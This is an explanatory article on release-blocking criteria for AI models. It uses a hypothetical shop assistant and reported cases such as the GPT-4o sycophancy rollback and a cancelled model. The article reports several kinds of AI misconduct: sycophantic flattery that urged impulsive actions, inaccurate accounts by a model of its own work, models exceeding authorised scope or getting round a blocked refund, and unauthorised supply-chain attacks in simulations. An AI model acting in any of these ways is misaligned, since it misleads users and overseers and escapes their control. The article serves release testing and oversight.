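# Release-blocking criteria for AI models: regressions, failed safety evaluations, rollback and post-launch fixes

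## What is decided when an AI model is released

Some weeks or months after releasing an AI model, a company will want to replace it with a newer version that should be better. Before each replacement, someone has to decide whether the newer version is fit to release. That decision rests mostly on tests, and some of the results are usually bad. Release-blocking criteria are the rules for which bad results stop a release and who may make exceptions.

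A hypothetical online furniture shop runs a customer-service assistant that answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders and can pay refunds of up to £50 without involving a human. The shop rents the underlying language model from a developer. It now wants to move to that developer's newer model, and has shortened the assistant's instructions at the same time.

### What counts as a release

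The *release candidate* is the exact version that the shop proposes to release to customers. It includes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the system prompt (instructions the model receives before every conversation), the filters that screen messages, the tools for orders and refunds, and the serving software that runs the model and passes requests to it. The shop compares the candidate with the *incumbent*, the version customers use now.

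For release decisions, "the model" should mean more than the weights, because faults elsewhere can also make a product worse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has twice published accounts of this happening to its products. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of degraded answers to three infrastructure faults. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, and the third came from new word-selection code that triggered a hidden compiler bug. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, but a routine load-balancing change raised that to 16% in the worst hour.

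The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concerns a programming assistant in the spring of 2026. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, shipped a caching change with a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Other companies using the same models through Anthropic's API were not affected. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the prompt line. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after shipping it.

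A bad prompt can cause serious failures. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI blamed a faulty system prompt rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, dates the problem to a July 7 update of "an upstream code path". Both articles rely on xAI's own diagnosis.

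Some guidance sets a higher threshold for a fresh review than these cases suggest it should. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, encourages developers to renew their governance processes for a "significant" update, such as one that adds video to a text model or connects it to live databases. None of Anthropic's three Claude Code changes seems to meet that description. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* has a better trigger for ordinary software, defining a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application. If "code" also includes prompts, settings and filters, the furniture shop has a workable rule that any change customers could notice is a release. Even a one-line edit should then go through automated tests, though an hour of them may be enough.

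### The usual order of steps

Developers describe broadly similar sequences of steps, starting with those that need no users. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, summarises the review process OpenAI described in 2025 as offline evaluations, expert testing, safety evaluations and then A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old. Anthropic lists benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and a first deployment to small groups.

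Offline tests run on stored cases. Suppose the shop keeps 1,000 past enquiries with agreed correct outcomes. The incumbent gets 930 right and the candidate 950, but the candidate gets 15 wrong that the incumbent got right. Each of those 15 is a *negative flip*. A *regression* is worse behaviour by the candidate than by the incumbent on something the shop measures. If all 15 flips concern damaged goods, the candidate may well have a regression there even though its total score is higher. The *margin* is the largest worsening the shop will tolerate, such as one percentage point on damaged goods. The shop sets it before anyone sees the results.

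Expert testing finds problems that the stored test cases miss. For example, two experienced service agents might spend an afternoon playing angry customers and notice that the candidate model apologises five times in one reply.

A *safety evaluation* tests whether a model causes, assists or fails to prevent harm, or acts outside its authority. For the shop, this means testing whether the assistant will give out another customer's address or pay a £400 claim as eight refunds of £50. The developer of the underlying model is concerned with wider risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the largest developers publish frontier safety policies that tie some of these results to release. When a candidate falls short, the shop may rely on a *compensating safeguard*, a control outside the model, such as a payment system that blocks a second refund on the same order.

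Customers get access to the candidate only after that. In a *staged release*, the developer first uses it in a small share of conversations, perhaps 2%, and widens access only if set conditions hold. Engineers call the first group of customers a canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. If the trial goes badly, the developer performs a *rollback*, returning customers to the earlier version. A *rollback drill* is a practice run of that return under realistic conditions, for instance with real traffic on a quiet day.

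If the trial goes well, the shop gives everyone access and keeps monitoring the assistant, because customers will ask things that are not among the 1,000 stored enquiries. The shop samples conversations, counts complaints and tracks what the assistant pays out.

### Release, hold or reject

At the end of each step, the developer can release the candidate to the next group of users, hold it until something specific happens, such as a repair or a larger test, or reject it and keep the current model. Repairing a held candidate technically produces a new one, and some of the earlier results no longer apply to it.

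A *release blocker* is a condition that stops the release until someone fixes it or a named person formally overrides it. The recorded override is a *waiver*. A *deferred fix* is a repair for a known problem that is scheduled for after launch, for example if the shop launches knowing that the assistant gets delivery dates wrong around public holidays and schedules the repair for next month.

Not every test should block a release. People weigh the result of an informing test, but the release can go ahead regardless. Software teams have used this distinction for years. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, has separate dashboards for blocking and informing tests. *Updating release blocking & informing alpha/beta coverage* (Elder, 2025) proposed overhauling both for features still in alpha or beta.

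Under the release rules for OpenShift, Red Hat's commercial platform built on Kubernetes, a test can block a release only if it covers something widely used, finishes in two to four hours, and gives false failures less than 1% of the time. A new test first runs for at least one sprint (a work period of a few weeks) and needs a success rate of 70% or more to become informing, which means its failures serve as warnings but don't block a release. After at least two more sprints, its owners can apply to make it blocking, and from then on they are expected to respond to a breakage within four working hours. The whole process takes at least nine weeks. A test that stays informing for two releases without promotion loses that status, which is sensible because people stop reading warnings that never lead to action.

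At the shop, the refund limit and customers' addresses belong on the blocking side. Average reply length can inform.

Who decides whether to release a model varies by organisation. Google had specialist engineers in its reliability organisation sign off launches, and their incentives put reliability ahead of other concerns. At OpenShift, business owners or their delegates approve which tests count in the main view of release readiness. In a small firm, the product manager will probably decide, and may also have promised the launch date, so it makes sense to write the criteria down early.

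Amazon's cloud division, AWS, publishes advice for this sort of team. Its *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* recommends recording thresholds, conflicts between them and the reasons for each choice, because a stricter limit on one harm can make something else worse. For example, if the shop's assistant double-checks every order number, it will pay fewer wrong refunds but answer more slowly. When a candidate misses a criterion, AWS's *Address unmet release criteria* prescribes documenting what remains unsolved and holding a stakeholder review of whether the business objectives still support release. A missed criterion therefore prompts a review but does not automatically block the release. A blocker in the sense used here is stricter, because the release stays stopped unless a named person signs.

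### Who is releasing, and what they control

A developer that hosts its own model controls every part of the release candidate. It can monitor how people use the model, restrict access and restore the old version. But central hosting also means one mistake reaches every user at once, including every company that builds on the model.

The furniture shop controls only the prompt, its own filters, the tools and the customer data, not the weights or the software that serves them. Its product can change because of something the shop or its supplier did. The shop still needs to run its own tests, since the supplier has never seen its refund policy. Partnership on AI likewise says it remains important for downstream companies to evaluate their specific uses. AWS wrote its *Responsible AI Lens* (2025) for companies that build on existing models, and states that it is not meant for teams designing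 general-purpose models. A company can both develop models and build products on them, as Anthropic did in the Claude Code case, where the models and the interface worked properly but the product built on them was at fault.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ability to correct the model, because anyone can download the files, keep them, and run them without the developer's filters. Partnership on AI notes that the original developer effectively can't decommission systems that others build from the weights. It therefore recommends testing before release whether outsiders could remove the safety features by further training. Google had a milder form of this problem with Android. Its engineers could fix Gmail in hours or days by sending new code to browsers, but they couldn't do this with phones, so they had to rework the launch checklist. For published weights,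 rollback means at most withdrawing the download and asking people to stop using the model, so the developer must rely almost entirely on tests before release.

### From launch checklists to the ML Test Score

Google's launch checklist began with experienced engineers who volunteered to advise other teams, because new staff kept repeating old launch mistakes. In 2004 the company made this a small full-time team. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, covers plain operational matters such as expected traffic, storage, and what happens when a machine fails. The list grew so much that Google for a time required a vice president's approval for each new question. Later the team wanted every question to have a justification, ideally a past launch disaster. Because engineers tend to sidestep a process they find too burdensome, the team also created a fast track for low-risk launches,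 such as a feature with no new server programs and less than 10% extra traffic. By 2008 some 30% of reviews fell into the low-risk class. For an AI product, though, the criteria in that example would let a one-line change to the system prompt through with too little review.

Machine learning needed more than this. In 2017 Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score*, published a rubric of 28 tests drawn from Google's experience with systems such as the prediction of clicks on advertisements. The tests fall into four groups of seven: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals:

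score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

A team with full marks in three groups and half a point in monitoring therefore scores 0.5 out of 7. Breck and colleagues warn that a system in this band may have serious holes in reliability. They rate anything above 5 as exceptional.

Several of the tests are effectively release criteria. An automated system must "bless" or "veto" each model before it serves users. Error on an important subgroup must stay below a fixed limit and must not rise by more than a set amount from the previous release, because a 1% gain in overall accuracy can hide a 50% fall in one country. New models should first serve a small fraction of traffic, and operators should practise rollback when there is no emergency.

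Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. Several teams had assumed that a larger service upstream would catch faults in their data, or that engineers running a larger system would notice when their predictions went wrong. The furniture shop would be making the same assumption if it left all testing to its supplier. Breck and colleagues compared the rubric's scores with people's general impressions of the systems and reported no failure rates, so a high score shows that a team tests a lot but may not mean fewer bad launches. The rubric also predates today's general-purpose assistants, and although it covers privacy and fairness, none of its 28 tests concerns deliberate misuse.

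Model updates pose a particular difficulty because nobody can fully specify the model's behaviour in advance. A shop that uses a model to answer customers can write down its refund rule and check a calculator against it, but it can't list every acceptable reply to a customer whose sofa arrived with a leg missing. If the shop tests the model on 1,000 stored enquiries, those are only a sample of what customers might ask, and the people marking the replies will sometimes disagree about the right answer.

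A language model's outputs also vary, because it normally picks each next word at random from a list of likely ones. The same question can get a good answer and then, a minute later, a bad one. Testing methods from ordinary software can miss such intermittent faults. Most blocking tests at OpenShift, for example, may run up to three times and need to succeed only once, which works for finding things that are permanently broken. Suppose the shop tested its refund limit that way, and the assistant broke the limit on one attempt in five. The candidate would fail only if all three attempts went wrong, so it would pass the test 124 times out of 125. For subtler faults, OpenShift runs the same job many times and analyses the results statistically. This can detect a fall in the pass rate from 99% to 85%, but it is the most expensive kind of test OpenShift lists.

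## The case for letting a failed test stop a release

When a candidate model does badly on an important test, a company can stop the release automatically or weigh the result against its other evidence. OpenAI has twice had to decide whether to release a model that looked better overall than the one it would replace but showed signs of a problem. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, although some of its testers had doubts. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become less honest about its actions and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised.

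### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, according to its account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, engineers try many small changes separately, combine them into a single model, and test that model for launch.

Most of this work happens after the model has learned to predict text. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers, which are scored using several measures called reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For example, some signals reward correct answers, and others reward answers that are safe or that users like. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

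The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the clicks probably made the problem worse. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

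The candidate did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style, and that the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related issues such as emotional reliance. It decided to launch on the strength of the good test results despite a few testers' unease, and now says that was the wrong call.

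The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday the fault was clear. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the damage. On Monday they started a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Some people had the faulty model for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a harm that affected one in 100,000 of them would have affected 5,000 people.

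A New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported that engineers narrowed many candidates down to the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The Decoder, summarising the investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, and that management approved it anyway to prioritise engagement.

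The newspaper reports that OpenAI had a specific warning about the fault that later forced the rollback, while OpenAI describes only a vague one. Even working only from OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers. He made this argument in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own.

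The A/B result also deserved less weight than it got. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the same kind of clicks. A model trained to please people should do well in a test of whether people are pleased, so the flattery that made the model faulty may also have produced the good result. Choosing the best performer from several candidates would make this problem worse, because the most flattering candidate has an advantage.

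A rule blocking releases that fail tests would not have stopped this update, though, because no test failed. OpenAI would have needed either a test for sycophancy or a rule that let the expert testers block the launch. At the time, its blocking safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and it used its tests for hallucination (confidently stating false things) and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

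OpenAI promised to change this by treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and by acting on rough measurements or testers' judgement even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and, in some cases, a trial phase for users who volunteer. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it, but later said one lesson was that no launch is "small".

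### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

Seventeen months later the incumbent was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October for use in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming assistant. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to the Cyprus Mail.

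The cancelled model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, according to the Journal's article, which Mint republished. It had also improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, which roughly means easing off when a task gets hard. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas compared with its predecessor.

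One was the model's honesty about its own work, as it didn't always tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model would carry on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

These faults are worse in combination. Suppose the furniture shop's payment system refuses a refund, and the assistant finds another way to send the money. If the assistant reports this accurately, staff can reverse the payment and block the route it used. If it reports that it followed the normal procedure, the shop may not find out until someone checks the accounts.

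The improvement and the regression may also be connected. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing it from giving up when it meets friction. A model that keeps trying will finish more tasks, but it will also get past some obstacles that were put there on purpose. Its average score across all the tests could therefore rise while it becomes more dangerous, which is a good reason to let a failed authorisation test block a release whatever the total score.

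Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests it failed by a fairly small margin. The press reports don't include the scores or the threshold, and it is unclear whether OpenAI set the threshold before seeing the results.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the behaviour, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched 50 days after the cancellation, on 17 November according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI released it anyway, so its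 release criteria evidently allow some regressions in honesty.

### How far the two cases go

None of the published accounts connects the two decisions, so they don't establish that OpenAI cancelled the launch because of what happened with GPT-4o. The cancellation fits the company's 2025 promise, which named deception and reliability, but recent break-ins and legal action are another plausible explanation. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and into Australia's public health insurance system. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company training new models without independent oversight. Launching a model known to exceed its authority would have been hard to defend that month, whatever OpenAI's rules said.

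The outcomes are also hard to compare. OpenAI's users experienced the problems with GPT-4o, but GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, so nobody knows how much harm its cancellation prevented, and it may have been very little.

The larger problem is that the public mostly hears about an overruled warning when the launch goes badly. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers warned that an update felt slightly off. How much that warning should have counted depends on how often testers had said the same about earlier updates that caused no trouble. OpenAI hasn't said how often that happened, and we can't estimate it from two cases at one company. Those cases also don't show that blocking releases works for other developers.

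These cases show that a model can please its users and do well in most tests and still have a serious fault, and that a large developer can cancel a model weeks before launch and release another within two months. But the case for blocking by default has to rest mainly on a more general argument about trade-offs.

### The expected-cost argument

Suppose the shop's candidate fails a test of whether it pays refunds for goods that nobody has sent back. The shop can release it anyway, or hold it for two weeks to repair and retest it. Let *p* be the probability that the failure reflects a real fault. Let *H* be the harm that the fault would do before the shop dealt with it, over and above any harm from keeping the incumbent. Let *C* be the cost of waiting. Releasing makes sense only if

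p × H < C

The test has failed 20 times before, and 9 of those failures were real, so *p* is 45%. A faulty assistant would wrongly pay about 200 refunds a week at £30 each, and the shop would need two weeks to notice. That comes to £12,000, and tracing the payments would cost another £6,000 in staff time, so *H* is £18,000. The new model would save the shop £1,500 a week, so *C* is £3,000.

0.45 × £18,000 = £8,100

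The expected harm is well above £3,000, so the shop should hold the release. Dividing *C* by *H* gives a break-even probability of one in six. The shop should wait unless it is at least five-sixths sure the failure is a false alarm.

But the person doing this calculation is usually not neutral. The shop's product manager has promised the new assistant for Monday, and the test fails on Friday afternoon. She thinks the failure is probably a quirk of the test, so she sets *p* at 30%. She assumes someone would spot the wrong refunds sooner than that, so she sets *H* at £12,000. A delay will annoy the sales team, so she sets *C* at £4,000.

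0.30 × £12,000 = £3,600

That is less than £4,000, so she releases the model. Each of her figures is wrong by only a third, and nobody could easily refute any of them that afternoon. But her errors all favour release, because she wants to ship, and two of them are multiplied together, so the combined error is enough to reverse a decision that was not close.

The argument applies even to an honest manager, though a dishonest one would make matters worse. The losses from a delay are certain and immediate, whereas the harm from a release is only possible and comes later. The harm may also fall on someone outside the company. The shop pays for its own wrong refunds, but if the assistant reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner, the customer suffers most of the harm. When OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, it could measure how much people liked the model, but it had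 no comparable figure for how many of them would take bad advice from it.

A rule written in advance removes most of this bias. In January nobody knows which candidate will fail the refund test or which release date the failure will threaten, so the shop can estimate *p*, *H* and *C* calmly and ask someone other than the product manager to check them. When the test fails on that Friday, the release waits, and she doesn't have to estimate anything. She can still ask for a waiver if she has a good reason, but someone will have to sign it.

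This argument doesn't justify blocking a release on every failed test. If a candidate writes longer replies than the incumbent and this would cause £1,000 of harm, a £3,000 delay isn't justified even if the fault is certain to be real. Blocking by default makes sense when the harm, *H*, is several times the cost of delay, *C*. This is often the case for safety failures, but often not for cosmetic ones.

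The case for letting a failed test stop a release is clearest when the release can't be undone. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish so that it could run more safety checks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could not take the model back once it was out, according to *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* on the Russian news site Rambler. Even a small probability of a serious fault can justify waiting in such cases, because the company can't limit the damage by rolling the model back, as it did within days with GPT-4o.

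### The incumbent may be worse

Blocking a release doesn't make users safe. It leaves them with the incumbent, which may have worse faults than the candidate.

In both OpenAI cases, the model that users were left with had problems too. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to The Decoder. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, users kept GPT-6 Astra, which has a mixed record. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks involve tampering with software that other people rely on.

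This objection is weak when a release is blocked over a regression, at least where one measure captures most of the danger. The model already in use is then the safer one, as GPT-6 Astra was in both areas that Jain named.

It is much stronger against fixed limits. Suppose the shop allows no leaks of customers' addresses, but the incumbent leaks an address in one of every 1,000 test conversations and the candidate in one of every 2,000. A strict block would keep the version that leaks twice as often, and *H* in the inequality would be negative. The shop could grant a waiver, but a better response would be to remove the assistant's access to addresses until a version passes, because the incumbent fails the test too. Companies often overlook this option, perhaps because they are focused on the launch.

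The decision is harder when a candidate fixes one danger and introduces another. If the new version closes a serious security hole but gives worse advice about returning damaged goods, automatically blocking it could do real damage. The developer of a hosted system can often apply the security fix to the current version and hold back the other changes. But if the same training produces both the fix and the fault, as may happen when making a model more persistent also makes it overreach, someone has to compare the harms.

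### False alarms and frequent releases

Eleven of the refund test's 20 failures were false, and blocking a release for a false failure delays an improvement for customers. Even so, blocking all 20 releases would have cost the shop £60,000 (20 × £3,000), less than the £162,000 that the 9 real faults would have cost if it had released them all.

The shop can also avoid almost half of the £60,000 by first checking whether each failure is real. If rerunning the test on more cases takes two days and exposes the false alarms, each false alarm costs about £430 instead of £3,000.

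Blocking releases by default works only if the list of blocking tests stays short, because false alarms add up. Suppose a developer has 50 blocking tests, and each wrongly fails 1% of sound candidates. If the errors are independent, a sound candidate has about a 40% chance of failing at least one test. People who see this happen every month will get used to signing waivers, and will eventually sign one for a real fault.

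DORA, a long-running research programme on how teams deliver ordinary software, has found that teams that make small, frequent releases tend to have a smaller share of their changes fail. Holding back releases could also make things worse, because the waiting changes pile up into one large release that is harder to understand and undo.

The finding is an association, and good engineering may well cause both the speed and the stability. Still, the point about size is probably right, and the GPT-4o update is some evidence for it. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked fine, and afterwards could say only that each may have contributed. If it had released them one at a time, it might have learned which one made the model sycophantic and could have withdrawn only that change.

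DORA's findings are compatible with blocking tests. They count against slow approval by committee and against blocks that leave good changes waiting behind a bad one. A team can release every day partly because automatic tests stop bad changes within minutes. Frequent releases also help a team correct its mistakes only if it notices them, and faults in AI models can be harder to notice than faults in ordinary programs. An ordinary program that breaks will often crash or return an error, which engineers see quickly, whereas users gave the sycophantic version of GPT-4o good ratings.

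Releasing to only 2% of customers would cut the shop's expected harm from £8,100 to £162. It would also cut the benefit of not waiting from £3,000 to £60, so on these figures releasing is still the worse choice. A small release can be worthwhile for what the shop learns from it, but the shop should first run a cheaper offline test if one can provide the same information.

### Competition

Bloomberg (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers. OpenAI cancelled the release the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products, and released the replacement only days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. A company that blocks its own releases may lose customers to one that doesn't.

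The inequality already includes the loss from delay as part of *C*, and people tend to overestimate that loss. It depends on the particular delay. OpenAI's delay left it with its existing flagship for about seven more weeks, and that model was less than a month old when the wait began. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the eventual replacement beat that flagship by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, so customers did wait for something valuable, though some of those gains may have come from work done during the delay. Nobody has published an estimate of the business that OpenAI lost.

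Releasing a faulty model doesn't necessarily avoid the delay. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update on 24 April, had returned to the old version by the 29th, and still had to fix the update. Similarly, if the refund fault is real, the shop will still have to withdraw the assistant and spend two weeks repairing it, only later. Releasing immediately saves the £3,000 only if the alarm is false, which happens 55% of the time, so the expected saving is £1,650, about a fifth of the expected harm.

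One version of the objection still holds. If customers move from a careful developer to a careless one, blocking a release may shift the harm elsewhere without reducing it, and leave the careful developer worse off. No company can solve this with its own release rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower development across the industry in the weeks before the cancellation, which at least suggests that they see the problem. But the worry applies mainly to a few frontier developers, since a business like the furniture shop is unlikely to lose customers over a two-week delay in improving its chatbot.

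### Weakening the tests

If a failed test always stops the release, a team under pressure has a reason to make the test easier. It can raise the margin, remove the awkward cases or reclassify the test from blocking to informing. It may also avoid writing new blocking tests, since each one could delay a release. The bias the rule was meant to remove from the launch decision then returns in the design of the tests, where fewer people will notice it.

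On 16 April 2025, shortly before the GPT-4o update, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI for giving deception a lower status in its safety framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An anonymous AI safety researcher found it reasonable to deal with disinformation through the terms of service, and pointed out that the risk of manipulation is hard to evaluate before deployment. The dispute was about persuasion and disinformation, so keeping the old category would probably not have caught a model that flattered people about their own ideas. But it shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge why a company revised its framework. Dropping a test that doesn't measure anything useful is good practice, but a company that wanted to avoid bad results would give the same explanation.

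A default block can't fully answer the objection that it gives teams a reason to weaken their tests. Removing the block wouldn't help, though, because a team that can ignore a failed test can release the same faulty model to customers without weakening the test. With a block in place, the team at least has to change something before release, and that change can leave a record.

The shop can make the refund test harder to weaken by putting someone in charge of it who has no stake in the launch date, such as the person who answers for the shop's losses. It can require a written reason for every change to the test. It should also apply each change only to later candidates. Then, even if the product manager softens the test on Friday afternoon, the model she has promised for Monday still has to pass the old one.

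## Deciding which tests block and at what score

Once the furniture shop has agreed that a failed test can stop a release, it should choose the tests by starting from the harms the assistant could cause. It would be easier to use the tests it already runs, but these mostly cover whatever was easy to measure. The shop could end up with an exact limit on reply time and no test of whether the assistant gives a customer's address to a stranger.

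### From harms to tests

The staff list the possible harms, one per line, in words the finance department would understand. "The assistant refunds goods that nobody has returned" is a better entry than "Poor policy adherence", because two people could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the latter had happened. A harm belongs on the blocking list if it would cost several times as much as a delayed release. Tests for the other harms can inform the release decision without blocking it.

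Each harm on the list then needs a test. If no test exists, the developer should keep the harm listed with a blank beside it, so that whoever approves the release can see the gap. Such a list might have drawn attention to OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test before the GPT-4o update.

The test for wrong refunds could be several hundred invented claims for goods still in the customer's home. The pass mark should be based on the loss the shop can bear. Suppose real customers make 400 such claims a week, and the shop will tolerate £300 a week in wrong payments. At £30 each, that is 10 payments, or 2.5% of the claims, so the assistant must refuse at least 97.5% of them. The shop can calculate this pass mark before it knows any model's score.

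The calculation works only if the test cases resemble real conversations, and safety tests are often much harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 avoided disallowed harassment content in 82.2% of a set of difficult conversations. OpenAI also had the model write a new final reply for each of a broad sample of recent real conversations, and estimated that about 0.056% of these replies might break its harassment policy. The failure rate on the difficult set is about 300 times higher. A minimum score of 99% would fail the model on the first test and pass it on the second, so copying another company's threshold is pointless without also copying its test.

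Each line also needs an owner, who keeps the test working and is accountable when it fails. The test must run on the exact release candidate, including settings such as how long the model may reason.

### Floors and limits on worsening

An *absolute floor* is the lowest score the shop will accept, whatever the incumbent scores. A *relative limit* blocks a candidate that scores worse than the incumbent by more than a set margin. Each blocks some candidates that the other would let through. Suppose the shop tests how often the assistant applies the refund rule correctly, with a floor of 95% and a margin of one percentage point.

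| Case | Incumbent | Candidate | Floor alone | Relative limit alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good version gets worse | 99% | 97% | Pass | Block | Block |
| The next one gets worse again | 97% | 95% | Pass | Block | Block |
| A bad version stays bad | 80% | 80% | Block | Pass | Block |
| A bad version improves | 80% | 90% | Block | Pass | Block |

With only the floor, the shop makes two releases in a row that pass, and the assistant's errors rise from one in 100 to five in 100. If the shop uses only the relative limit, it can keep releasing assistants that get one case in five wrong, as long as none is much worse than the last.

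Using both rules closes these gaps but also blocks the improvement in the last row. In that case, the shop needs a waiver, or it can stop the assistant from handling refunds until a version passes.

A relative limit can also let quality slip slowly. If every release is 0.9 points worse than the one before, each passes, but a score of 99% falls to 95.4% after four releases. The shop can prevent this by also rerunning the best earlier version on the same cases and comparing each candidate with it.

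A floor, or minimum score, works for harms where someone can say in advance how much is tolerable. A relative limit, which caps how far a score can fall, is better for qualities such as tone, because nobody knows what a score of 83 means but a fall from 90 to 83 is clearly bad. Tests of how the model handles refunds should have both a floor and a relative limit.

A relative limit would have had to account for GPT-5.5's regressions. On OpenAI's difficult conversations, the model scored below GPT-5.4 Thinking in six of nine categories of disallowed content. The score for extremism fell from 100% to 92.5%, and the score for hate from 94.3% to 86.8%. OpenAI traced the fall on hate to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. It found most of the regressions statistically insignificant, meaning chance could explain them, and released the model.

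That may well have been right. But the published table gives no pass marks, so an outsider can't tell what result would have stopped the release. With a one-point limit, someone would at least have had to explain the extremism score before launch.

### A gate made of five floors

In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) used a blocking list of this kind for four weeks on a marketing analysis assistant that only people inside the company could access. The assistant had eight specialised agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every time engineers merged new code, a program ran a set of test questions on the new build (the candidate) and measured five things.

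| Measure | Required | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept across a long conversation | At least 90% | 100% every time |
| Reply time that 95% of replies beat | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers citing a source where one was needed | At least 80% | 50–100% |

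A build that met all five requirements received the label PROMOTE. A narrow miss meant HOLD, and engineers would review the build. If any score fell below 70% of its target, the label was ROLLBACK. That name is misleading, because in this study it meant rejecting a build before release, and no users were returned to an earlier version.

Over the 38 runs, covering more than 20 internal releases, the gate promoted 36 builds, held none and rejected two. The rejected builds were the first two, in which only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Maiorano then worked out what the gate would have decided without some of its measures. Both rejected builds would have passed without the citation measure, but removing the safety measure would not have changed any decision.

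The study is decent evidence that a floor can catch a broken citation feature. It offers almost no evidence about blocking releases on safety scores, because no build scored below the safety floor. Maiorano also reports that no promoted build led to a rejection in later runs, but those runs used the same gate, and the product had no outside customers who could have found what the gate missed.

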